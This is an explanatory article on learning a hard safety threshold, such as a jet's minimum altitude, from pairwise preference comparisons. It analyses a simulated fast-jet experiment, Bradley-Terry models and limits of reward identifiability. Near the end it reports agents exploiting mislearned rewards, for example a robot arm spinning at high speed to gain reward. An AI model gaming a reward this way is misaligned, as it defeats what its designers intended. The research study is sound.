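# How many pairwise comparisons it takes to learn a safety threshold

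## What does it mean to learn a safety threshold from comparisons?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. A reward function gives each step of the agent's behaviour a number, higher for better, and training adjusts the agent to make the total as large as possible. Someone has to supply the reward function. A video game already has a score to use, but flying a jet has none, and pilots who recognise good handling at once often cannot explain what makes it good. A popular approach is to show a person pairs of recordings of behaviour, ask which in each pair is better, and fit a reward function to a few hundred or a few thousand answers.

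Much of what people want from a machine is a matter of degree, which pairwise comparisons are well suited to teach. A minimum safe altitude is different because an aircraft is either above it or below it, and flying well otherwise does not make up for going below. Whether comparisons can teach such a limit depends on how many comparisons people answer, how many different flights they cover and how the pairs are chosen.

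### One pair of flights

Suppose one jet chases another in two simulated flights, each three steps long. The step-by-step recording of a flight is called a trajectory, and the measurements recorded at each step are called features. This example uses two features, the distance to the other jet and the altitude, both in the simulator's units. In flight A, the chasing jet follows at distances of 30, 26 and 22 and altitudes of 80, 70 and 60. In flight B, it stays closer, at distances of 24, 21 and 20, but flies lower, at altitudes of 70, 55 and 48.

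Now score them. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, wrote a four-term reward function for a simulated chase of this kind. Two of its terms are

$$R = -\big(|\text{dist} - 20| + 100 \times [\text{alt} < 50]\big)$$

where the square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Flight A earns −10, −6 and −2. Flight B earns −4 and −1, and then −100 for its last step, at altitude 48. The sum of the rewards along a trajectory is its return, so A has a return of −18 and B a return of −105.

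A comparison is a labeller's answer to the question of which of the two is better. The labeller can be a person or a program. One that judges by the things in the formula will pick A. The learning program receives only that answer and the two lists of features, so it doesn't have the 50, the 100, or the fact that altitude mattered. Bewley and colleagues recorded 30 features per step, and their chase formula used four of them.

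### From returns to answers

Labellers make mistakes, more of them when two trajectories are about equally good. The usual way to express this is the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one trajectory rises with its advantage in return, along a logistic curve:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\left(\dfrac{G(B) - G(A)}{\beta}\right)}$$

Here $G$ is the return and $\beta$, the temperature, sets how error-prone the labeller is. For the two flights with $\beta = 50$, the exponent is (−105 + 18)/50 = −1.74, and the probability of the answer "A" is 0.85. At $\beta = 20$ it is 0.99, and in the limit as $\beta$ goes to zero, the labeller always picks the flight with the higher return. If flight B had levelled off at 52 instead of 48, its return would have been −5, and the probability of "A" at $\beta = 50$ would have been 0.44.

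The logistic curve is a convention. In *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) start from the wider family of curves that never fall as the advantage grows and that make the chances of the two possible answers add up to one. This family includes a curve that jumps straight from 0 to 1, which describes a labeller who never errs.

The program learns by using the formula in reverse, searching for a reward function under which the recorded answers would have been probable. Suppose one candidate contains only the distance term, and another also contains the altitude term. The first gives "A" a probability of 0.44 and the second gives it 0.85, so this single answer favours a reward function with an altitude limit by about two to one. A program choosing among 30 features and every possible cut-off needs much more evidence than that.

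### Counting comparisons and trajectories

Such a dataset contains K comparisons among N distinct trajectories. N trajectories form N(N − 1)/2 different pairs, so 4 flights make 6 pairs and 200 flights make 19,900. K can't exceed the number of pairs unless labellers compare some pairs more than once. Repeating a comparison is useful when labellers make errors, and K then has no upper limit. Drago and colleagues analyse schemes that give the labeller the same pair many times.

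K measures the labeller's effort, and N measures the variety of behaviour the labeller sees. A thousand answers about 50 flights take as long to give as a thousand about 500, but if none of the 50 flights went near altitude 50, the answers contain no information about what happens there.

How and when the pairs are chosen also matters. Passive data are comparisons between pairs drawn at random or fixed in advance. For example, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, paired each new flight trajectory with randomly chosen earlier ones. Active querying means choosing each new pair based on the answers so far, to focus the labeller's time on questions whose answers are still in doubt.

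### How the method spread

Researchers were already learning from people's rankings of behaviour in the early 2010s, mostly in small problems with hand-written features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made this approach standard in deep reinforcement learning, where large neural networks represent both the agent and the reward function. Its method ran three processes at once. The first trained the agent against the current estimate of the reward function. The second cut the agent's behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and sent pairs of clips to a human labeller, favouring pairs for which the predictions of several copies of the reward network differed. The third refitted the reward networks to all the labeller's answers so far, using the Bradley-Terry model with the added assumption that a labeller answers at random 10 per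 cent of the time, because people make mistakes even when one clip is far better than the other.

The labellers were contractors who were given a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds over a typical answer. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for each simulated robotics task. Across all their experiments with people, which included Atari games, the human time ranged from half an hour to five hours, and the feedback covered less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. The method seemed to need little human time, but these figures are a poor guide to how much feedback it takes to learn a safety threshold, because the researchers describe the rewards in the robotics tasks as linear or quadratic in quantities such as distance and velocity, and mention no sudden drop.

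Drago and colleagues attribute the more recent surge of interest to large language models. Developers of these models either fit a reward function to people's comparisons and train the model against it, or train on the comparisons directly and leave the reward function implicit. Researchers also continue to work on robots and control. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) train simulated robot arms and walking robots from comparisons. They try to fix a mismatch between labellers, who judge whole stretches of behaviour, and most training methods, which rely on a separate estimate for each step. Researchers disagree somewhat about what to show the labeller. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for comparing single moments, because it says they are easy to judge and give a richer signal, and adds whole trajectories as an option. Christiano and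 colleagues had found that short clips were nearly as quick to compare as single moments and much more helpful.

Some of the newest work is specifically about safety limits. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn a limit from comparisons, but they also collect a "safe" or "unsafe" label for each trajectory, because a ranking alone does not determine where behaviour becomes unacceptable. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) addresses the problem that an answer usually reflects several aims in unknown proportions. For example, someone who prefers flight A to flight B may be objecting to B's altitude, or may just like A's steadier descent.

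### A slope, a cliff and a rule

The distance term in the chase formula changes gradually. Moving from 30 units away to 29 gains one point, and moving to 28 gains another, so a small error about the ideal distance lowers the reward only slightly. The altitude term is constant from 500 down to 50, drops by 100 just below 50, and stays at that lower value down to the ground. A feature value at which the reward drops abruptly like this is a hard threshold.

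However, even a steep drop in reward at the threshold still allows trade-offs. Suppose that a pilot could stay 30 units nearer the ideal distance for 20 steps by dipping below 50 for one of them. The dip loses 100 points but avoids losing 600, so the reward function ranks the dipping flight higher, and a well-trained agent will dip. A constraint rules this out because, as Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain in *Position*, a solution that violates a constraint is inadmissible however well it scores. They worry that a fixed penalty lets a requirement erode unnoticed. Lowering the weight on a safety term relaxes the requirement, as raising the permitted level of harm would, but it looks like routine tuning. They accept penalties for soft preferences, where people want a trade-off.

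The usual mathematical form of a constraint in reinforcement learning, which Li and colleagues also use, keeps two separate accounts. The agent maximises its expected return, subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d$$

where $c$ is a cost for each step (say 1 below altitude 50 and 0 above), $\gamma$ is a factor just under 1 that discounts later steps, and $d$ is the most cost that the designer will accept. This is looser than it sounds. The limit applies to an average over flights, so unless $d$ is zero, some flights may break the altitude limit while the agent as a whole complies. A study of heating and cooling control, *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026), sets out the options for a single requirement: a penalty with a fixed weight, a penalty whose weight grows as long as the average violation is too high, or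 a filter that moves every proposed action into the set that a model predicts to be acceptable. Only the filter works step by step, and it depends on the model being right.

The penalty and the rule recommend the same flight if the drop at the threshold exceeds everything the agent could gain by crossing it and a flight that respects the limit is possible. The size of drop needed varies with the task. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, notes that penalty methods often need large or problem-specific weights before agents respect a limit, and that large weights cause problems such as noisier training and excessive caution. An agent trained with a badly tuned weight can still break the limit, as *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (2025) warns about penalties for overspending on bridge maintenance.

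### What counts as recovering the threshold

"The program learned the altitude limit" can therefore mean that the learned reward function has its cut-off in the right place, at 50; that the drop in reward there is large enough to outweigh what an agent could gain by crossing; or that an agent trained on the learned reward stays above 50. People tend to conflate these claims, but one can easily be true while another is false.

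Imagine an agent with only two routes. The low route spends one step at altitude 45 and keeps the ideal distance throughout. The high route never goes below 60 but loses 30 points on distance. The first row below gives the true reward function, and the others give three that a program might have learned. In the last row, the other jet also flies higher, so the low route loses 30 points on distance instead.

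| Reward function | Return, low route | Return, high route | Agent flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: cut-off 50, drop 100 | −100 | −30 | high |
| Cut-off 50, drop 10 | −10 | −30 | low |
| Cut-off 40, drop 100 | 0 | −30 | low |
| Cut-off 40, drop 10, other jet higher | −30 | 0 | high |

With a cut-off at 50 and a drop of 10, the location is correct, but the agent still breaks the limit because it loses only 10 points and saves 30. With the cut-off at 40, the drop is large enough but in the wrong place, so altitude 45 carries no penalty. The last reward function is wrong in both respects, yet the agent obeys the limit because it has no incentive to fly low. Anyone who watched only those flights would conclude that it had learned the limit, but it would take the low route if the other jet came back down.

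A learned drop can be large enough without equaling the true drop. A learned drop of 31 would have been sufficient here, although the true drop is 100. In a task where crossing gains 150 points, even the true drop would be too small.

Even a reward function with the right cut-off and a steep drop does not guarantee the behaviour, because the agent has to find good flights as well as score them. In Bewley and colleagues' 2023 experiments, an oracle (a simulated labeller that uses a known reward function) answered the comparisons. In two tasks other than the chase, their rule-based reward functions predicted the direction of the oracle's answers better than neural networks did, but the agents trained on them typically did somewhat worse by the oracle's reward function. In the chase, the best rule-based reward function had the cut-off at 50 and a low reward beneath it, but the agent still went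 below 50 in 8 of 500 flights. This count does not show whether the fault lay in the rest of the learned reward or in the agent's planning, which relied on a learned model of the aircraft and looked only ten steps ahead.

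## What did the fast-jet experiment learn about its minimum altitude?

Bewley and colleagues want to turn the judgement of fast-jet pilots into software that can score a flight and explain the score. Their 2023 paper is a proof of concept. Collecting answers from pilots would have been expensive and hard to organise, so an oracle instead of pilots answered every comparison, using a known formula. This makes the results less realistic, but it lets anyone compare the learned reward function with the formula and see what is missing, which a study with pilots would not allow. They had already published most of the results in 2022, when they also published the algorithm line by line.

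### The chase and its 1,000 comparisons

The agent has 20 steps of about one second each to chase a jet that flies an erratic path. At every step it sets its own pitch, roll, yaw and thrust. The simulator includes gravity and air resistance, but the researchers make no claim that it is realistic. The oracle's full formula adds two terms to the distance and altitude terms given earlier:

$$R_{\text{chase}} = -|d - 20| - 10\,\theta - 5\,|\phi| - 100 \times [h < 50]$$

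Here $d$ is the distance to the other jet and $h$ is the altitude. The added terms use $\theta$, the angle between the direction the agent's jet points and the direction of the other jet, and $\phi$, the bank angle of the agent's jet. In the main experiments, the oracle always picked the flight with the higher return.

The researchers chose the 30 features with the help of aerospace engineers, and included altitude along with measurements such as closing speed, horizontal distance and g-force. The program therefore didn't have to derive altitude itself. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) criticises the method for needing hand-crafted features, which makes it impractical for learning from images.

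The researchers did ten runs, each with a budget of 1,000 comparisons among 200 flights (K = 1,000 and N = 200), or about 5 per cent of the 19,900 possible pairs. The oracle compared each new flight with about five earlier ones, which the program picked at random. The program then built a new reward function from all the answers so far, and the agent used that function to plan the next flight. As a result, the first flights in a run were mostly poor and the later ones much better.

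### How the program builds a reward tree

A reward tree is a reward function made of if-then rules, each of which tests one feature against a cut-off. The rules sort each step of a flight into a group, called a leaf, and all steps in a leaf earn the same reward. The program builds the tree in four stages.

It begins by giving each whole flight a score, so that flights that won their comparisons score higher. If flight $j$ beat flight $i$, the Bradley-Terry model gives that answer a probability that depends on the difference between their scores, $g_j - g_i$. The program looks for the scores that make all the answers together most probable:

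$$\min_{g} \sum_{(i,j)} -\log \frac{1}{1 + \exp(g_i - g_j)}$$

Next, it works out a reward for each leaf. It divides each flight's score evenly among the steps of that flight and then averages over all the steps in the leaf:

$$r_l = \frac{1}{n_l}\sum_i n_{il}\,\frac{g_i}{T_i}$$

where $n_{il}$ is the number of steps that flight $i$ spends in leaf $l$, $n_l$ is the total number of steps in the leaf, and $T_i$ is the length of the flight. Suppose that one 20-step flight has a score of 30 and another has a score of 4. Each step of the better flight is worth 1.5, and each step of the worse one 0.2. A leaf with five steps from the better flight and fifteen from the worse one gets a reward of (7.5 + 3)/20, or about 0.53.

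Because of this even division, if a flight dips below altitude 50 for one step and loses its comparisons as a result, the other 19 steps are marked down as much as that one. A leaf for low altitude gets a low reward because the flights that went there did badly overall, and the calculation doesn't estimate the penalty of 100.

In the third stage, the program chooses the rules. It starts with a tree that has a single leaf and tries every feature with every cut-off midway between neighbouring recorded values. It adds the rule that leaves the fewest answers wrongly predicted, and repeats this until no single rule helps or the tree has 100 leaves. It then removes rules one at a time and keeps the version with the best balance between wrong predictions and size. This pruning can remove a correct rule that matters in only a few comparisons.

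### A rule at 50

To measure how well an agent does with a learned reward function, Bewley and colleagues use the oracle regret ratio:

$$\text{ORR} = \frac{J_{\text{oracle}} - J_{\text{learned}}}{J_{\text{oracle}} - J_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $J$ is an agent's average return according to the oracle's formula. Of the three agents, one plans with the formula itself, one plans with the learned reward function, and one acts at random. A ratio of 0 means that the agent using the learned reward function did as well as the one using the formula, and 1 means that it did no better than the random agent. The ratio can be negative, possibly because an imperfect planner sometimes does better with a learned reward function than with the true one.

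The researchers compared the trees with neural networks and with trees that used an older way of choosing rules. They also tried two other tasks, joining another jet on a straight path ("Follow") and approaching a runway ("Land").

| Task | Neural network | Reward tree | Older reward tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 (−0.010) | 0.120 (0.057) | 0.284 (0.158) |
| Chase | −0.030 (−0.051) | 0.040 (−0.011) | 0.126 (0.065) |
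| Land | 0.014 (−0.030) | 0.050 (0.011) | 0.062 (0.010) |

*Oracle regret ratio: median of ten runs, with the best run in brackets. Lower is better.*

The researchers then examined the chase tree with the lowest regret ratio. It has 17 leaves and uses all four features in the oracle's formula, and one of its rules gives a low reward below altitude 50.

A small amount of data gives that rule strong support. The leaf for low altitude contains only 30 of the run's 4,000 steps, from four of its 200 flights. But 49 comparisons paired one of those four flights with a flight that visited the neighbouring leaf above the limit, and the oracle preferred the other flight every time. The four flights spent an average of 7.5 steps in the low leaf, for an average penalty of 750 points, so an error-free oracle would rarely prefer one of them.

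It also helped that the four flights, which the paper's examples identify as numbers 18, 21, 47 and 48, all came in the first quarter of the run. The program drew each new flight's opponents from all the earlier flights, so an early flight had many more chances to be compared again. Under this schedule, flight 18 would be expected to have about 17 comparisons in total, and flight 200 only five or six. If these four had come at the very end, the rule would have been based on fewer than half as many answers. At least one late flight, number 191, also went below the limit, but the tree sorted its low steps into a different leaf.

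The agent that broke the limit in eight of 500 flights was using this tree, and eight violations are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. Bewley and colleagues described the agent in 2022 as keeping "narrowly above" the limit. They don't give the same count for an agent that plans with the oracle's own formula. That count would help to separate violations caused by the planner from those caused by errors in the tree.

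The tree's altitude rule may also have a gap. Another leaf contains several steps to which the oracle gave very low rewards, and the researchers suggest that splitting this leaf, perhaps at altitude 50, would improve the tree. Some low-altitude steps therefore probably ended up in a branch with no altitude test.

All of this describes a single tree, which the researchers picked from ten for its low regret. They don't report how many of the other nine had a rule at 50. The landing formula also has a hard threshold, a penalty of 10 for touching the ground before the runway, and they don't report whether any tree learned it.

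### The same budget with a different method

The older trees did worse on altitude with the same number of comparisons and flights and the same error-free oracle. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) had introduced reward trees with a different test for adding a rule, which chose the rule that most reduced the variance of the flight scores within the leaves. According to Bewley and colleagues, even the best chase tree of this kind did not appear to have learned the altitude limit precisely, and its agent often failed to close in on the other jet when it flew low.

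A likely reason is that variance gives little weight to rare events. In the 17-leaf tree, the low-altitude leaf held 0.75 per cent of all steps, so splitting it off would have changed the total variance only slightly. But 49 comparisons, about 5 per cent of the total, were between a flight that had gone that low and one that had not. A method that counts wrongly predicted answers is therefore more likely to add the rule. The number of comparisons needed to learn a threshold depends partly on how the program uses them.

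### The missing distance

The successful tree did not learn that the oracle's formula gives its highest reward at a distance of 20. The lowest cut-off in the tree's distance rules is 43.3, so those rules don't distinguish between 40 units, 20 units and a near-collision. Under the oracle's formula, flying at a distance of 43 instead of 20 loses 23 points per step, or 460 over a whole flight, which is more than the penalty for four steps below the altitude limit.

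Surprisingly, the agent's performance did not seem to suffer. Its regret ratio was −0.011, so it did very slightly better than an agent that used the true formula. Bewley and colleagues suggest that some of the tree's extra rules gave helpful guidance. For example, the tree penalises widening the gap between the jets, which encourages the agent to keep approaching even where no distance rule applies. This penalty is a good substitute for a distance target while the agent is too far away, but when the agent is too close, it discourages the agent from backing off.

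The tree's rewards also correlated well with the oracle's, at 0.903 across all the steps in the run. The researchers noticed that the ideal distance was missing because they could read the tree's rules, but someone who saw only the correlation and the regret ratio would have had no reason to suspect it.

### Too few comparisons, or the wrong flights?

Bewley and colleagues suggest that the program may not have had enough comparisons to make the distinction, and that active querying might find such subtleties efficiently. They did not test this. In the 2022 paper, they had written that active querying was not their focus and that random pairing performed satisfactorily.

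If a simple shortage of comparisons were the cause, more comparisons should have helped. The researchers tried more than 1,000 comparisons with the number of flights fixed at 200 and found little improvement. This is only weak evidence against their explanation. The extra pairs were also random, so few would have been between two flights at close range, and the measures of improvement did not cover the distance rules.

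The problem may have been that hardly any flights got close enough to the other jet for comparisons to show that 20 is better than 40, however many comparisons were made. Flight 191, which the researchers describe step by step, is slight evidence of this. It came almost at the end of the run, but it was still more than 43.3 units from the other jet after 16 of its 20 steps. However, flight 191 was unusual because it then went below the altitude limit, and the papers don't say how many of the 4,000 steps were closer than 43.3 units.

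Even if there were plenty of close flights, the program rarely compared them with each other. About 235 of the 1,000 comparisons would have been between two of the first 50 flights, and only about 35 between two of the last 50. Most agents reached their final level of performance well before flight 200, so the flights that could best distinguish a good distance from an excellent one probably came late. Bewley and Lecue had warned that collecting answers at a constant rate favours early pairs, and had corrected for this by asking for more answers as training went on. The schedule in the aircraft experiment had no such correction, so it gave extra weight to the early flights that revealed the altitude limit and left few comparisons for refining the distance.

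The even division of scores may also be a cause. A flight that closes in to 20 units usually passes through 40 first, and both steps get equal credit. Bewley and Lecue saw something similar when 62 people compared attempts to cross a maze and reach food. Most attempts that reached the upper third of the maze went on to the food, so the program rewarded the entire upper third. The agent trained on this reward learned to solve most of the maze but had no incentive to go the rest of the way. Altitude is easier to learn because a flight can do everything else well without going below 50, so good flights don't normally include low steps.

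The shape of the reward could also matter. A single rule is enough for the altitude limit, but the distance penalty rises on both sides of 20, so a tree needs at least two rules to mark out the best range. The program adds one rule at a time, and only if it helps immediately. Bewley and colleagues list this short-sighted search as something to improve. It could explain why the tree has no rule marking 5 units as too close. It is a less convincing explanation for the missing rule at 30, which should have helped by itself if enough flights had crossed that distance.

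With the same budget, the neural networks had a median regret ratio of −0.030 in the chase, and their agents' flights were almost indistinguishable from those of an agent using the true formula. The answers may have contained enough information about distance, which the tree failed to extract. But we can't conclude from the low ratio that the networks learned the ideal distance, because the best tree also had a negative ratio without learning it.

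Some of the best evidence comes from a different task, with a person instead of an oracle making the comparisons. Bewley and Lecue had one participant compare attempts to land a simulated spacecraft, with a budget of about 600 comparisons. In one run, the program collected all the answers during the first 100 attempts. The resulting tree rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed. In another run, the program spread the same number of comparisons over more attempts. The tree then penalised descending faster than 0.55, a hard threshold, and the agent landed softly. In both runs the program chose pairs actively, favouring attempts that looked promising or uncertain, so active querying alone did not prevent the crashes. These are only two runs with one person, but they suggest that when the comparisons happen, and what behaviour is available to compare by then, can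 matter more than the number of comparisons.

The most plausible version of the researchers' explanation seems to be that there were too few comparisons between late, close flights, and that the even division of scores made the problem worse. They could check this easily because the oracle is a formula. It could answer several hundred more questions about the closest flights among the same 200, and the program could then rebuild the tree. If a rule near 20 appeared, too few answers had been the problem. Otherwise, the fault would lie in the flights or in the tree-building method.

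### Smaller budgets and wrong answers

The researchers also tested how performance changed with the amount of data and the share of wrong answers, using five runs for each setting. They varied the number of comparisons while keeping the original 200 flights, and the number of flights while keeping the original 1,000 comparisons. Raising either number improved performance little, and cutting either to a quarter (250 comparisons or 50 flights) did not reduce it greatly. In all three tasks, about 20 per cent of the oracle's answers could be wrong before performance fell significantly.

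These results are encouraging for learning good flying in general but provide little evidence about learning safety thresholds. Bewley and colleagues measured the regret ratio and the rank correlation, which compares how the learned reward function and the oracle order a separate set of 200 flights from best to worst. They did not report whether the reward functions learned from smaller datasets still included the rule at 50.

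Regret is an average, so rare violations barely affect it. If each of the eight low flights had spent a single step below 50, the average loss over 500 flights would be 1.6 points per flight. A flight that stays one unit too far from the other jet for 20 steps loses 20 points. A change in the tree that doubled the number of violations would therefore affect regret much less than a slight change in distance.

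With 250 comparisons instead of 1,000, about 12 would support the altitude rule instead of 49. That might still be enough, because all 49 answers pointed the same way. Cutting the number of flights could do less harm than expected, because the four flights behind the altitude rule were all among the first 50. But another run might have no low flights that early.

The tolerance for wrong answers may also not extend to every kind of error. The researchers produced the errors with the Bradley-Terry model, under which an oracle makes most of its mistakes on pairs that are nearly equal. If one flight has a penalty of 750 points and the other has none, the oracle will almost always choose correctly, even when its overall error rate is 20 per cent. Its errors would fall mainly on finer distinctions, such as the one between 20 and 30 units. The test does not cover other kinds of mistake, such as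 a pilot overlooking a brief dip below 50. The researchers also tried an oracle that gave less weight to the earlier part of each flight, and found both the trees and the neural networks fairly robust to it.

### Later work with pilots and drones

Bewley and colleagues called for studies with real experts, and expected those experts to disagree about what good handling is. Bewley's doctoral thesis from January 2024, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents*, includes the aircraft work and still lists thorough user evaluations in real-world domains as future work. No published study appears to have had fast-jet pilots answer the comparisons and then checked whether the program learned a minimum altitude.

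Cilan (2026), in *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning*, used recordings of a professional pilot from Turkish Aerospace to train agents that reproduce aircraft manoeuvres. The reward comes from these demonstrations rather than from comparisons between pairs of flights, so the pilot has to fly each manoeuvre exactly as the agent should.

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), the closest study with human comparisons, a person compared 1,000 pairs of acrobatic drone flights, and the researchers checked the answers against a reward function they had written by hand. Leaving out 76 ties, the person's answers matched the function on only 60.7 per cent of the pairs. That mismatch is far above the 20 per cent of wrong answers that the fast-jet method could tolerate, but the researchers attribute it to the hand-written function missing what the person valued.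 An agent that learned from the person's answers flew a powerloop, an acrobatic loop, in simulation and on a real drone. When a human labels the pairs, there is no correct formula to compare the learned reward function with, so a missing distance target like the one in the chase would be much harder to notice.

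## What can comparisons reveal about a threshold, and what stays hidden?

A reward function can contain errors that no number of comparisons will correct, because the wrong function and the right one predict the same choices by the labeller. Researchers noticed in 2000 that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, according to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026). In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what stays ambiguous even with unlimited data, for several kinds of data including comparisons. Whatever they found to be ambiguous will also be ambiguous in any real experiment, where data is limited.

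### Worse, or unacceptable?

Suppose that each step of a flight earns 0 at altitude 50 or above and −100 below it. Adding 1,000 to both rewards raises the return of every 20-step flight by 20,000. The differences in return between flights stay the same, and so do the answers to all the comparisons. The answers therefore can't distinguish a reward function that appears to prohibit low flight from one that gives 900 points for each low step.

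Comparisons can show that flying low is worse than flying high, but not that it is unacceptable. A labeller who thinks every flight was dangerous may give the same answers as one who would have accepted them all. This is why Li and colleagues also ask whether each trajectory is safe.

The constant matters when flights differ in length. An extra 1,000 points per step adds 5,000 more to a 25-step flight than to a 20-step one, so an agent that can choose when a flight ends has a reason to prolong it. In the landing task, a flight usually ends because the jet has reached the runway, so Bewley and colleagues made all the learned rewards negative to discourage the agent from prolonging flights. They chose this themselves rather than learning it from the oracle's answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead adds 50 pairs with computer-generated answers to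 offset the problem, and the learned reward functions then lead to near-optimal behaviour more often.

Comparisons of whole flights also leave some freedom about when the reward arrives. Skalse and colleagues show that the answers don't change if the reward for moving from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ becomes

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $a$ is the agent's action, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\Phi$ is any function that has the same value in every starting situation. Let $\Phi$ be −100 below altitude 50 and 0 above it, and let every flight start above 50. With $\gamma$ close to 1, the new reward function deducts about 100 extra points when the jet drops through 50 and pays about 100 back when it climbs out. (The flights in this analysis never end, so a jet that stays low also gets the points back, a little at a time.) Anyone who read the new function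 would see a large bonus for climbing through 50, which the labeller never intended.

These ambiguities are harmless if the agent only has to find the best flight in the environment where the labeller made the comparisons, but they can cause problems in other environments. The comparisons don't restrict the reward for situations that could not arise in the original environment. If the simulated jet could never go below 60, the learning method alone would determine the learned reward below 60. Drago and colleagues try to recover a reward function that is accurate everywhere, including in situations that a well-trained agent would avoid, but even their target doesn't determine the constant.

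### How large is the penalty?

An error-free labeller only ranks the flights, so the size of a penalty has to be inferred. Suppose that one flight spends a single step below 50 and gains 30 points on distance. If the labeller picks the other flight, the penalty must be more than 30. If a second low flight gains 460 points and the labeller picks it, the penalty must be less than 460. Further trade-offs can narrow this range, but if the labeller always picks the higher flight, there is no upper limit. The labeller picked the higher flight in all 49 comparisons behind the altitude rule in the fast-jet tree. Where the low flight was also worse in other respects, the answer doesn't set a lower limit either, because the labeller would have picked the higher flight even without a penalty.

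Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change an error-free answer either. Such answers can establish at most an exchange rate, for example that one low step is worth between 30 and 460 units of distance.

A rough exchange rate is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a jet can gain 30 points by flying at 55, where a gust has a 10 per cent chance of pushing it below 50 for one step. The risk is worth taking if the penalty is 100, because the expected loss is 10 points, but not if the penalty is 400, because the expected loss is 40. Both penalties fit the answers above. Skalse and colleagues conclude that even error-free comparisons are too ambiguous to guarantee the best behaviour in an environment where outcomes depend on chance. They show that comparisons between gambles provide more information. For example, if a labeller would accept the risk of that gust for 30 points, the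 penalty must be below 300.

A labeller who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who doesn't, because under the Bradley-Terry model mistakes become rarer as the difference in score between the two options grows. If two flights differ only in one low step and the temperature is 50, the labeller picks the higher flight 73 per cent of the time when the penalty is 50, 88 per cent when it is 100, and 98 per cent when it is 200. Repeating the question therefore reveals the size of the penalty. This works worst for the most serious limits, because mistakes become so rare: at a penalty of 500, the labeller makes about one in 22,000 answers.

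It also depends on the model being right, as Skalse and colleagues stress. Doubling both the rewards and the temperature doesn't change the labeller's choice probabilities, so the program has to know the temperature. If the labeller also answers one question in ten at random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the share of correct answers is 93 per cent at a penalty of 200 and 95 per cent at any penalty above 500.

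### Where exactly is the cut-off?

How much a flight reveals about the position of a threshold depends mostly on the flight's lowest point. Suppose a labeller compares six flights that differ only in altitude. Three incur the penalty and have lowest points of 31, 40 and 46. The other three don't incur it and have lowest points of 53, 60 and 75. Any threshold above 46 and up to 53 fits all the answers. More answers about the same six flights can't narrow that range, but a new flight with a lowest point of 49 would cut it almost in half.

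The fast-jet program tries only midpoints between recorded altitudes. If no flight recorded an altitude between 46 and 53, it could only put the cut-off at 49.5, which is close to the truth by luck. Real flights usually descend through the gap and record altitudes inside it, but then a higher cut-off with a smaller penalty can fit as well as a lower cut-off with a larger one. For example, a flight that passes through 52, 49 and 46 loses 90 points if the cut-off is 53 and the penalty is 30 per step, and also if the cut-off is 47 and the penalty is 90 per step. To distinguish the two, the labeller has to compare flights that spend different numbers of steps at each height.

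A designer can set the cut-off somewhere other than the middle of the gap. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes a robust approach to the "feasible set", the set of reward functions that fit the data equally well. For a safety limit, a cautious choice is the top of the gap. With a cut-off of 53 instead of 49.5, the agent loses a few units of usable airspace, but no flight that obeys the cut-off can break the true limit.

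### Blaming the wrong feature

So far the flights have differed only in altitude and distance. In a real dataset, flights that go low may also be fast, badly aligned or far from the other jet, and we can't tell from the labeller's answer which of these was the reason. The early flights behind the fast-jet tree's altitude rule were probably poor in several ways. Bewley and colleagues point out some more informative answers among the 49. For example, flights 43 and 56 had low estimated returns, but the oracle still preferred them to the low-altitude flights 21 and 47. The tree also uses some features that are not in the oracle's formula. Bewley and colleagues take this as a sign of causal confusion, which means relying on features that accompany good behaviour but don't make it good.

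Tien, He and colleagues (2022) describe *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* as the first systematic study of this problem. They used three simulated tasks in which a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. To get trajectories of varying quality, they replaced some of a well-trained agent's actions with random ones. An oracle then gave 52,326 answers, the number of pairs that 324 trajectories can form. A neural network learned a reward function from these answers, and a new agent trained on that function for a million steps.

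| Task | New answers predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward functions gave the failing agents higher returns than the successful ones, so the agents did not fail because they were poorly trained. In the reaching task, fast arm movements happened to correlate slightly with high reward in the data. The agent exploited this by folding its arm and spinning much faster than in any recorded trajectory. When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant features such as joint speeds, performance in this task improved greatly.

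The feeding robot's mistake resembles the missing distance target in the chase. Almost all the recorded spoons approached the mouth from the front, so "closer to the mouth is better" and "further back is better" predicted nearly the same answers, and the agent learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head. Similarly, if almost every flight stays more than 20 units from the other jet, "closer is better" fits the answers as well as "20 is best".

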